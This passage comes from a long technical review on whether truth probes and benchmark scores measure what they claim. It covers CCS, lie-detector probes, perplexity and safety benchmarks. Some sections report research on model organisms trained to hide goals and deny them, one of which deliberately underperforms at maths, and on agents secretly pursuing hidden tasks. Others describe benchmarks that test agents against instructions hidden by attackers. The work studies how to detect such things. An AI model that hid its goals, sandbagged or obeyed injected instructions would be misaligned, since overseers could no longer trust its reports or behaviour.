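Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal whatever h is. For example, h could be whether the question mentions a dog, or the result of a coin toss. Another theorem in the paper covers imperfect probes. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions flips the probe's answers to those questions, but doesn't change the consistency loss or a version of the confidence loss that treats 0 and 1 alike.

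The proofs do not show that such a probe can be linear or that training will find it, but they do show that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth. As with the tied results described earlier, something other than the objective determines which result is chosen. Here that includes the prompt's wording, the probe's starting weights and, above all, salience.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why salience has so much influence. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. Subtracting the averages gives each a mean of zero, so the variance of their difference is

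Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

This is large when X and Y are far from zero, which makes the probe confident, and have opposite signs, which makes it consistent. CCS therefore favours much the same directions as principal component analysis (PCA) applied to the differences within pairs. A direction of high variance is not necessarily the important one.

The experiments support this. In the tests by Burns and colleagues, taking the top principal component of the differences (PCA) gave 70.1% accuracy, about one point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods question by question and found that they agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. (Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions.) PCA does not use the consistency requirement, so that requirement cannot explain much of the success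 of CCS.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that the problem arises in practice. They wrote prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, then added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free methods had classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA now sorted the reviews by the added word. So did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, and some did so with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels could still classify sentiment, so the information was still present.

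In a more natural version, each prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. As the team notes, they may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than found a representation of what Alice thinks. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who never identifies a text as about a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer, though PCA mostly did not.

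These effects vary between models. In one instruction-tuned model, Alice's opinion had an effect only after the prompt had repeated it several times. Laurito and colleagues found that her stated opinion had weaker effects in the models they tested, and they could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result in any of the three models they tried.

"Banana" can mislead CCS even though the word appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model also represents *combinations* of features. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Its average over all the "positive" texts is 0, so subtracting the average leaves it unchanged. Within each pair it takes opposite values, as the loss requires, and the sign of the difference shows whether the word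 was "Banana" or "Shed".

Their repair, *cluster normalisation*, averages the two activations in each pair, groups the pairs by these averages, and subtracts the "positive" and "negative" means separately within each group. Truth cancels in a pair's average but the added word does not, so the grouping can depend on the word but not on truth. In the "Banana" group, every "positive" text has the value +1 on the misleading direction, so subtracting the group's mean leaves 0. The truth direction remains because the group contains both good and bad reviews.

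In the random-word test on the model Mistral-7B, this method raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of PCA from 51% to 81%, compared with 94% for a probe trained with labels. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, while PCA hardly changed (68% to 69%). The method cannot distinguish the model's own knowledge from knowledge the model simulates. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, CCS was about ten points more accurate than with a plain prompt, regardless of the normalisation.

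### Harder data

The added words and opinions were artificial, and a defender of label-free methods could reply that real data would rarely contain them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on more realistic data. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried *bootstrapped prompting*, in which a model's own answers serve as examples for its next round of answers. They also tried an *easy-to-hard* probe, which is trained with labels on statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to the real task. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B.

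The arithmetic data came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The methods had to choose the correct solution from a pair. One solution in each pair, chosen at random, had an extra feature, such as a professor's agreement, heavy punctuation or an unusual tense. The professor's agreement lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. For most methods, punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and tense by less than 2. The team thinks these differences reflect how salient each feature is to the model.

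The political data, LIAR, consists of statements that fact-checkers have rated, with a separate and uncorrelated label for political leaning. Every method's answers followed leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly every method's answers still followed leaning more closely than correctness when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The comment-moderation data, Civil Comments, gave a similar result: when the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. These results are more troubling than the banana test because nobody had to plant the distracting feature.

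Canavan and colleagues also tested data in which the answer hardly varies. If every claim in the training data is correct, all the "True" texts are true and all the "False" texts are false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference in truth along with the difference in the last word. CCS and PCA did get much worse on such data. But they did as well as usual or better when every claim was incorrect, which the same argument does not explain.

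The security task used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Probes were scored by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use those sequences, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

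Combining methods helped a little. The team trained probes on both the CCS loss and easy labelled examples. They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, weighted by how well each probe agreed with the rest or by how well it did on the easy examples. On LIAR, the ensembles built from principal components were the only methods whose answers followed correctness more closely than politics when the prompt asked for correctness. No combination scored above 0.75 on the mostly safe command data, and none fixed overconfidence on questions with no factual answer. The team tested for overconfidence on a mixture of maths and political opinions. A score of 50% meant that a method's truth scores were equally spread out on both, and 100% meant that almost all the spread came from the maths. No label-free, easy-to-hard or combined method reached 60%.

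Cluster normalisation also brought no appreciable improvement for CCS or PCA when the maths prompts included the professor's agreement. It works if the distractor divides the data into clean groups that the researcher can find and subtract, which was probably easier to arrange with two random words.

A newer method has a different objective and a related weakness. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that maximises

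α × Σ log P(each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the language model's own probability and α sets the balance. The best labels are therefore those that the model finds easiest to predict from one another without contradiction. Fine-tuning on them matched fine-tuning on correct labels for maths solutions and for questions about common misconceptions. In guessing an author's gender from blog posts, the method reached 80%, while people managed 60%.

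Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. The prompt asked which of two poems was better, and the poem labelled better was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. The test is extreme, since nothing in the prompt pointed to the sun, but it shows that the method can only find a concept that is already salient to the model in connection with the task. The method's successes on maths and misconceptions are evidence that correctness is salient in those tasks.

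### Probes trained with labels

Without labels, nothing specifies what the probe should find. Adding labels rules out "Banana", which does not match them, but the probe can still learn anything that matches the labels throughout the training data.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such rivals in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Three models answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character as someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. A person checked all 8,916 answers. The team counts a false answer in character as a lie if it contradicts what the model reliably says as an assistant, for the practical reason that the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is in character. Others might say that a model playing a character is not lying.

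In these data the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, reveals the label, because true answers always follow "You are a helpful assistant". The team therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. Then they built three test sets in which truth runs against one rival each:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows a game that rewards wrong answers, so that a wrong answer becomes the more probable next one.
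- **Persona belief.** The prompt states that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that her reply may or may not agree with this.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer has round brackets, and the wrong answer has square ones.

The team ran eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for some of these and for the probe it proposes.

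| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
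| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The proposed probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third row shows why the probe fails. Its training data paired the same true statements with opposite instructions, so the labels recorded only which instruction was given. The probe does well when the prompt reveals the label, but falls below chance when both answers follow the same prompt. Unnatural pasted text does not explain such drops, because the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.33 to 0.99 when the team placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead.

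A probe that had learned nothing would score 0.5 on the compliance test, so a score of 0.03 means that the probe ranked nearly every obedient wrong answer above the disobedient correct ones. Only one of the earlier probes scored above 0.5 on this test, and it ranked the role-play answers mostly backwards. On the two Gemma models, however, several earlier probes passed the compliance test but failed others.

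The proposed probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the marker that ends the assistant's turn. It is trained on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, along with negated versions. The important addition is a set of "forced-opposite" questions, where the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" when the correct answer is "Yes", or the reverse. The training data include both answers, labelled by whether they are factually correct. The true answer to these questions goes against the instruction and is improbable, so a probe cannot fit the labels by tracking obedience or probability.

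The team added its changes one at a time, which shows what each contributed. Reading the plain-text probe at the end of the turn raised its role-play score from 0.63 to 0.90 but left compliance at 0.16. Adding the forced-opposite questions to the chat version raised compliance from 0.11 to 1.00. A researcher who tracked only the role-play score would have stopped after the first change, which did not correct what the probe measures.

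Perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are expected after such training. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. Across the three models, the average never fell below 0.90, though the probe did worst on characters from fictional worlds. For a British wizard played by Gemma 3, the probe scored 0.69 when both answers followed the wizard's prompt.

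*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, raises a similar doubt about its own probes, which may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The study partly eases this doubt with another probe, which separates the false claims people of a past era believed from those they rejected. That probe's direction is almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth probe does not simply measure how acceptable a claim would be to the character.

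### More varied training data

The most favourable evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, each labelled by whether the final reply is a knowing falsehood. In most of them, the user follows an honest or deceptive answer with a question like "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply is "Yes" or "No". Each of these replies is true half the time, and earlier dishonesty does not reveal the label. The team also balanced true and false replies and controlled for length and the number of messages. Where models had written their own lies, the team added text from elsewhere so that a probe could not identify lies by authorship.

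The probes did well on tasks very different from this training. In one test, AI agents worked on an assigned task while some also pursued a hidden one. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false alarm rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task steps than a separate language model did. Results kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

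Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on lies that no reader could detect from the text. In one test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All four types of probe scored at least 98% on every model except the smallest. Another test used eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish an organism's false denial of its own goal from its honest denial of a goal it did not have. The best-performing type scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five organisms, and 81% and 83% on two that concealed a gender.

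On the remaining organism, trained to underperform at maths, the score was 63%. The team argues that this model believes it has the goal only when something in the conversation reminds it. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the score rose to 93%. Similarly, one organism had a hidden goal only when the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. The probe was almost perfect with that prompt, but when the prompt described a free user, it caught only 2% of the denials of that goal, at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

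These explanations are plausible, and they count against the rival explanation that the probe merely recognises trained denials. An organism is trained to deny its own goal, so such a probe should have flagged the maths organism too. But without an independent measure of belief, any miss could be excused by saying that the model had no such belief. In the free-tier case, whether the probe failed depends on what it is meant to detect. If a lie is a statement that contradicts what the *current* persona holds true, the probe was right not to flag the statement. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the persona's sincerity does not excuse the miss. In either case, an auditor who talks to the model only as a free user learns nothing about the goal.

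A simpler method did about as well as the probe on the hidden goals. It asks the model whether it replied truthfully and measures how much more probable an admission is than a denial. The median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3% for this baseline and 90.8% for the probe. The probes helped more on hidden tasks. Anyone who plans to use a probe should also run this baseline, because it needs no training data and no access to the activations.

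### Separating truth from its rivals

A probe's fit to its training data may not show whether it tracks truth or a rival property. Suppose its score is a × truth + b × rival, where truth and the rival are each +1 or −1. If the two always match in the training data, the score is (a + b) × truth, and the fit depends only on a + b. A probe with a = 1 and b = 3, which mostly follows the rival, fits as well as one with a = 4 and b = 0. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an exact case, in which every training answer complies with its instructions. Fitting then cannot separate truth from the prescribed answer, even though a linear probe could still recover truth from the activations.

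The probe with a = 1 and b = 3 has an AUROC of 1 on new data in which truth and the rival still match. It scores 0.75 when they are independent, which looks fairly good, and 0 when the rival always opposes truth. This last test is therefore the most informative, but passing it shows only that a is larger than b, so a probe with a = 4 and b = 3 also scores 1. The researcher needs data with all four combinations of truth and rival to estimate both weights. The average difference in the probe's output between true and false answers is 2a when the rival is held fixed, and the average difference between the rival's two values is 2b when truth is held fixed.

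Before training a probe, the researcher checks how well each difference between the true and false training examples predicts the label on its own. Von Klinski and colleagues did this for likelihood in their role-play data and found that the true answer was more probable in 83.1% of pairs, so a detector of probable text would have looked like a fairly good lie detector. For each property that predicts the label well, the researcher needs a test that separates it from truth.

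| Rival | How it comes to match truth | A test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to be honest or to lie | The instruction decides the label | Put true and false answers after the same instruction |
| Likelihood | Models usually find true answers more probable | Use earlier examples to make the false answer more probable |
| Compliance | A lie usually breaks the rule to be honest | Make the correct answer break a formatting rule |
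| A character's opinion | Characters in the data are usually right | Assign opinions at random, or give the character a false belief |
| Another property of the text, such as politics or toxicity | The model represents it more strongly than truth | Use data with separate labels for both, and compare the probe with each |

If a rival property explains the probe's output better than truth does, the researcher can add training examples in which that property and truth conflict, as they do in the forced-opposite questions. The next test should then use a different format, because the probe may learn the added examples as a special case. The researcher can instead change the claim and report, for example, that the probe detects disobedience. Either way, only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

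No list of rival explanations is complete. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on tests of three rivals (likelihood, persona belief and compliance), and 1.00 when each role-play answer followed its own prompt. But it scored 0.17 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Something other than those three rivals must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

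## Scoring and ranking models

People choosing between models compare benchmark scores and rarely look at activations. A score can track something other than the ability it is named after, just as a lie detector can track obedience instead of lying. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure its *construct validity*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. The target quantity is how good or safe a model is in a stated respect, but the tools used to estimate it reward likelihood, the variance a summary explains, or the share of test items that a rule counts as safe.

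### Likelihood and readable topics

A *topic model* describes a collection of documents as mixtures of topics, where each topic is a list of words with probabilities. The usual score is *held-out likelihood*, the probability the model gives to documents it was not fitted to. But people mostly use topic models to browse and summarise text, so they need topics that make sense to a reader.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, checked whether the two go together. They fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers then took two tests. In one, they had to find an intruder added to the five most probable words of a topic, which is easy if the words are dog, cat, horse, pig, cow and apple. In the other, they saw the start of an article and four topics, and had to find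 the topic to which the model gave a low probability in that article.

The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted new documents best, but its topics did worst in both tests. Its lead in prediction was modest, with the best likelihood in three of six comparisons and the best score in five of six on a related measure, the average rank it gave to the words that actually occurred. Across all the models, higher likelihood was associated with slightly worse agreement with people. In one topic, the model grouped "taxis" with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", and seven in eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder.

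The test may be slightly unfair to the correlated model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that if its topics resemble each other, an intruder from a neighbouring topic is hard to spot even when the topic being tested is coherent. Still, the likelihood depends only on the probabilities of the words, not on whether the topics are coherent, so a model can improve it by splitting topics more finely than any reader would.

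### Perplexity on long texts

For language models, the standard form of likelihood is *perplexity*,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(each token, given the text before it)).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. Low perplexity on long documents is weak evidence that a model can use them, though developers often cite it, because most tokens are predictable from the last few sentences and the average counts all tokens equally.

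Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a report depend on something many pages earlier. Model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.50 on ordinary tokens and 0.90 on these long-range ones. Model B gives 0.52 on ordinary tokens and 0.05 on the long-range ones. Model B ranks higher because its perplexity is lower (1.97, compared with 1.99 for Model A), even though it makes almost no use of the earlier pages.

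*What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a test where a model must retrieve a number from one line of a very long list. Most of the expected reply repeats the question, and only the number requires the list. When the researchers varied the length of the list, perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the other tokens hardly tracked it.

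Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so the team used a strong model to find the tokens that matter. For each token, the strong model predicts it once with the whole preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. The token counts as a key token if

log P(full text) − log P(short text) > 2 and log P(full text) > −2.

The first condition means that the distant text raised the token's probability at least 7.4 times. The second excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with that text, with a probability below about 14%. On the list task, the two conditions together distinguished answer tokens from other tokens with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the first alone. *LongPPL* is the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens only. In the example above, it is 1.1 for A and 20 for B.

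Fewer than 10% of the tokens in a set of government reports met the first condition. Across nine models, ordinary perplexity on those reports had correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33 with three long-text benchmarks, where a useful score would be close to −1. LongPPL's correlations were −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84. The method needs the strong model to select the key tokens. When each model selected its own, the scores did not distinguish good models from bad, presumably because a weak model selects only the few tokens on which it already uses the distant text.

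Fang and colleagues also changed the training loss. They weighted each token by P(full text)/P(short text), capped at 5, while fine-tuning models on long texts. In the best case, accuracy on the list task rose from 24% with the ordinary loss to 46% with the weighted one. Most other gains were much smaller, and a few were slightly negative.

Nine models from different developers differ in many ways. For a more controlled comparison, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data, varying only details of the architecture, and then extended them all to longer texts. Scores on one long-text benchmark ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The loss at the end of the extension accounted for 6% of the variation in those scores, and perplexity on held-out texts accounted for at most 39%. The number of suspect design choices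 in a model, out of four, accounted for 67%. LongPPL agreed closely with the benchmarks here too. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, now predict LongPPL to calculate how much long-text training a model needs.

Reweighting helps only with the question it was designed for. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used LongPPL to judge strategies for step-by-step reasoning on short texts, where LongPPL reached correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for plain perplexity. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), plain perplexity predicts performance well on short tasks but much less well on long ones.

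Averaging may not be perplexity's only fault, but Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) agree that it can hide errors. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, they prove this for a common type of transformer. If such a model can confidently copy one sequence of any length, then at sufficient length there is another sequence that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. Suppose a model copies zeros with 99.9% confidence. When it has to copy 999 zeros and then a one, it gives the one a probability of 0.001 and writes 1,000 zeros. Its perplexity on the correct string is 1.008, compared with 1.001 when it correctly copies 1,000 zeros, and the gap shrinks as the string gets longer.

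Choosing better tokens would not solve another problem, which is that perplexity combines how often a model is right with how confident it is. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65 on yes/no questions. One that is right 90% of the time and always 99.9% confident has a worse perplexity, 2.00, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident errors. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. On strings as long as those in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings, higher perplexity went with higher accuracy, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities. LongPPL could have the same weakness, so accuracy is a better measure when correct answers matter and can be counted.

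### How one component comes to dominate

A buyer may look at a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark instead of a single test. Principal component analysis of such tables nearly always yields one large component on which every benchmark has a positive weight, and researchers call this component general capability.

Its size follows from the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose that each of b benchmarks has a variance of 1 and that every pair has a correlation of r. The first component is then the average of all the benchmarks, and its share of the variance is

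(1 + (b − 1)r) / b.

If 12 benchmarks are unrelated, the first principal component accounts for 1/12 of the variance, or about 8%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.79, it accounts for 81%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79 and found 79.4% of the variance in the first component. The percentage therefore mostly restates the average correlation and adds little evidence about what causes the correlation.

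The correlation in turn depends on which models are in the table. Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of overall progress, with variance V, and something specific to the benchmark, with variance 1. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of V/(V + 1). If the models span many years and V is 4, the correlation is 0.8 and the first of 12 components holds 82% of the variance. If they all came out in the same season and V is 0.25, the figures are 0.2 and 27%. The benchmarks are the same in both cases. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and gives a similar warning, since models released years apart will come in the same order on almost any test. (A *rank correlation* compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.)

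### Counting the components

Analysts often use *parallel analysis* to decide how many components are more than noise. They generate many tables of random numbers with the same shape as the real table and record the sizes of the first, second and later components in each. They keep a real component only if it is larger than a chosen share of its random counterparts, usually 95%.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance and the second was borderline. The second had positive weights on benchmarks for agents that use computers and negative weights on video, vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which could have made models from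 the same family look more alike than they are. But the pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

Zhu asked a narrower question using a larger table, a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as office tasks and customer service, and Zhu asked whether these measure anything beyond general test-taking. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and applied two tests to the 96 model configurations with complete scores.

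The structural test was whether the four economic benchmarks shared a separate factor. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but sets aside the variance specific to each benchmark. Zhu first removed the variation that release date predicted from every benchmark. Parallel analysis then kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks had no separate factor. They did share one when Zhu extracted three factors, but the rule chosen in advance did not justify extracting that many.

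For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors computed from them. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero. Zhu concludes that the tests give conflicting results.

Some of the disagreement arises because parallel analysis sets a high threshold for keeping a component. The component variances of 12 standardised benchmarks add up to 12. The first component accounted for 9.53, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven. The second needed 1.57, or 64% of the remainder, to be kept, and it had 0.91. A second ability could easily be smaller than that threshold and still be real and useful for prediction.

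The predictive result held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, although those fitted worse. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight academic benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. This suggests the table contains more than one dimension, but gives no reason to think economic work is the extra one. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu left the other three in the table. Hiding all four at once would have better tested whether they add something new.

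### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same table. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so whatever raises it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each needing separate work to improve, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

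In the calculation above, V could represent the growth of one ability, or a developer's habit of improving coding, mathematics and law a little with every release. The formula gives the same correlation either way, so the variance of the first component cannot distinguish between them. The difference matters for forecasts because, if one ability is growing, better coding would bring better legal work without further effort.

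The Claude component is some evidence that these abilities are separate, since extra work on agents did not make those models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. The spending is also inconclusive, because specialised training might improve other skills too.

Model size complicates both readings. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard was largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that removing the part of the scores that size could predict lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. In one statistical model, size influenced several abilities, which in turn influenced the scores with some error. This model fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis and had no such dominant factor. It also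 predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on principal components, which treats measurement error as variance to explain.

Most developers no longer publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date predicted about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, too wide to establish that the share fell.

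A direct test of whether a general ability underlies benchmark scores would train a model on a single skill and measure unrelated skills, which should also improve if it does. Epoch AI proposes a test that needs no training: check whether general capability predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. However, it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Comparing models released at the same time would help a little, because it would rule out shared progress over time as the source of the correlation, but richer developers may still be ahead on everything. Without better evidence, a general index is a reasonable summary of past scores but a poor basis for claims about what caused them.

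### Safety scores and general capability

If one component runs through most benchmarks, it may run through safety benchmarks too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a simple check:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks, and give every benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Use each model's position on the first principal component as its capability score.
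3. Arrange the safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and compute its rank correlation with the capability scores.

For 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, the first component explained 70.8% of the variance. (The formula above gives 70% for the benchmarks' average correlation of 0.675.) MT-Bench, which researchers used at the time to measure alignment with human preferences, had a capability correlation of 78.7%, higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had a capability correlation of 62.1%. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark and present the gain as progress in safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

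A high correlation between safety scores and capability is a good reason for suspicion, but it cannot establish what a benchmark measures. Developers may work harder on safety in their bigger models, which would make safety and capability rise together even if they were different things. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues say, because a test that returned random numbers would have a correlation near zero.

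Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied these ideas to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They asked whether a developer could use any one of four safety benchmarks in place of another:

- **R-Judge** shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe.
- **InjecAgent** and **AgentDojo** test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads.
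- **AgentHarm** asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps, and measures how much of each task it completes.

The team ran them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Only five had AgentDojo results, which is too few to conclude much, but 18 had results on all three of the others.

### The judge that always answers "unsafe"

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and *recall* is the share of unsafe records that the judge catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

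F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Now take a judge that answers "unsafe" without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. If a share π of the records is unsafe, then a share π of its verdicts is correct, so its precision is π. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a judge that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of (2 × 0.527)/(1 + 0.527) = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If 90% of the records were unsafe, a judge that labels every record unsafe would score 0.95.

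F1 has this property because it gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. *Specificity*, the share of safe records that the judge correctly calls safe, does give this credit but has the opposite flaw, since a judge that always answers "safe" scores 1. *Balanced accuracy* averages recall and specificity, so a judge that always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5.

Models with similar F1 scores can differ greatly as judges. OpenAI's o3-mini had a specificity of 0.97, a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.70. Llama-3.1-8B called nearly everything unsafe, with a specificity of 0.04 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Those two figures also imply an F1 of about 0.70, so a buyer who compared the models by F1 would have thought them equally good judges.

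### Different rankings and a vanishing trade-off

The models rank differently on the other benchmarks. Each of the first four models in this table had the highest score of all 18 models in one column, and the fifth had the lowest AgentHarm score.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | R-Judge balanced accuracy | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
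| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The benchmarks can all be right, because recognising danger, resisting an attacker and refusing a harmful request are different behaviours. Nobody can identify the safest model until the buyer says which behaviour matters.

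Llama's first place on AgentHarm needs particularly careful interpretation because an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. The score is 1 minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completes, so a small model may score well partly because it is unable to finish the task.

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only +0.02 between R-Judge specificity, which measures how well a model recognises safe records, and AgentHarm safety. When they had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models that recognised safe records well tended to comply with harmful requests. It would have been easy to invent an explanation for this apparent trade-off, for instance that a model that is lenient when judging records is also lenient towards requests.

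Chance could explain the first figure. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their rank correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When the team drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The later figure is also uncertain, since leaving out one developer at a time moved it between −0.22 and +0.39.

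### What remains after adjusting for capability

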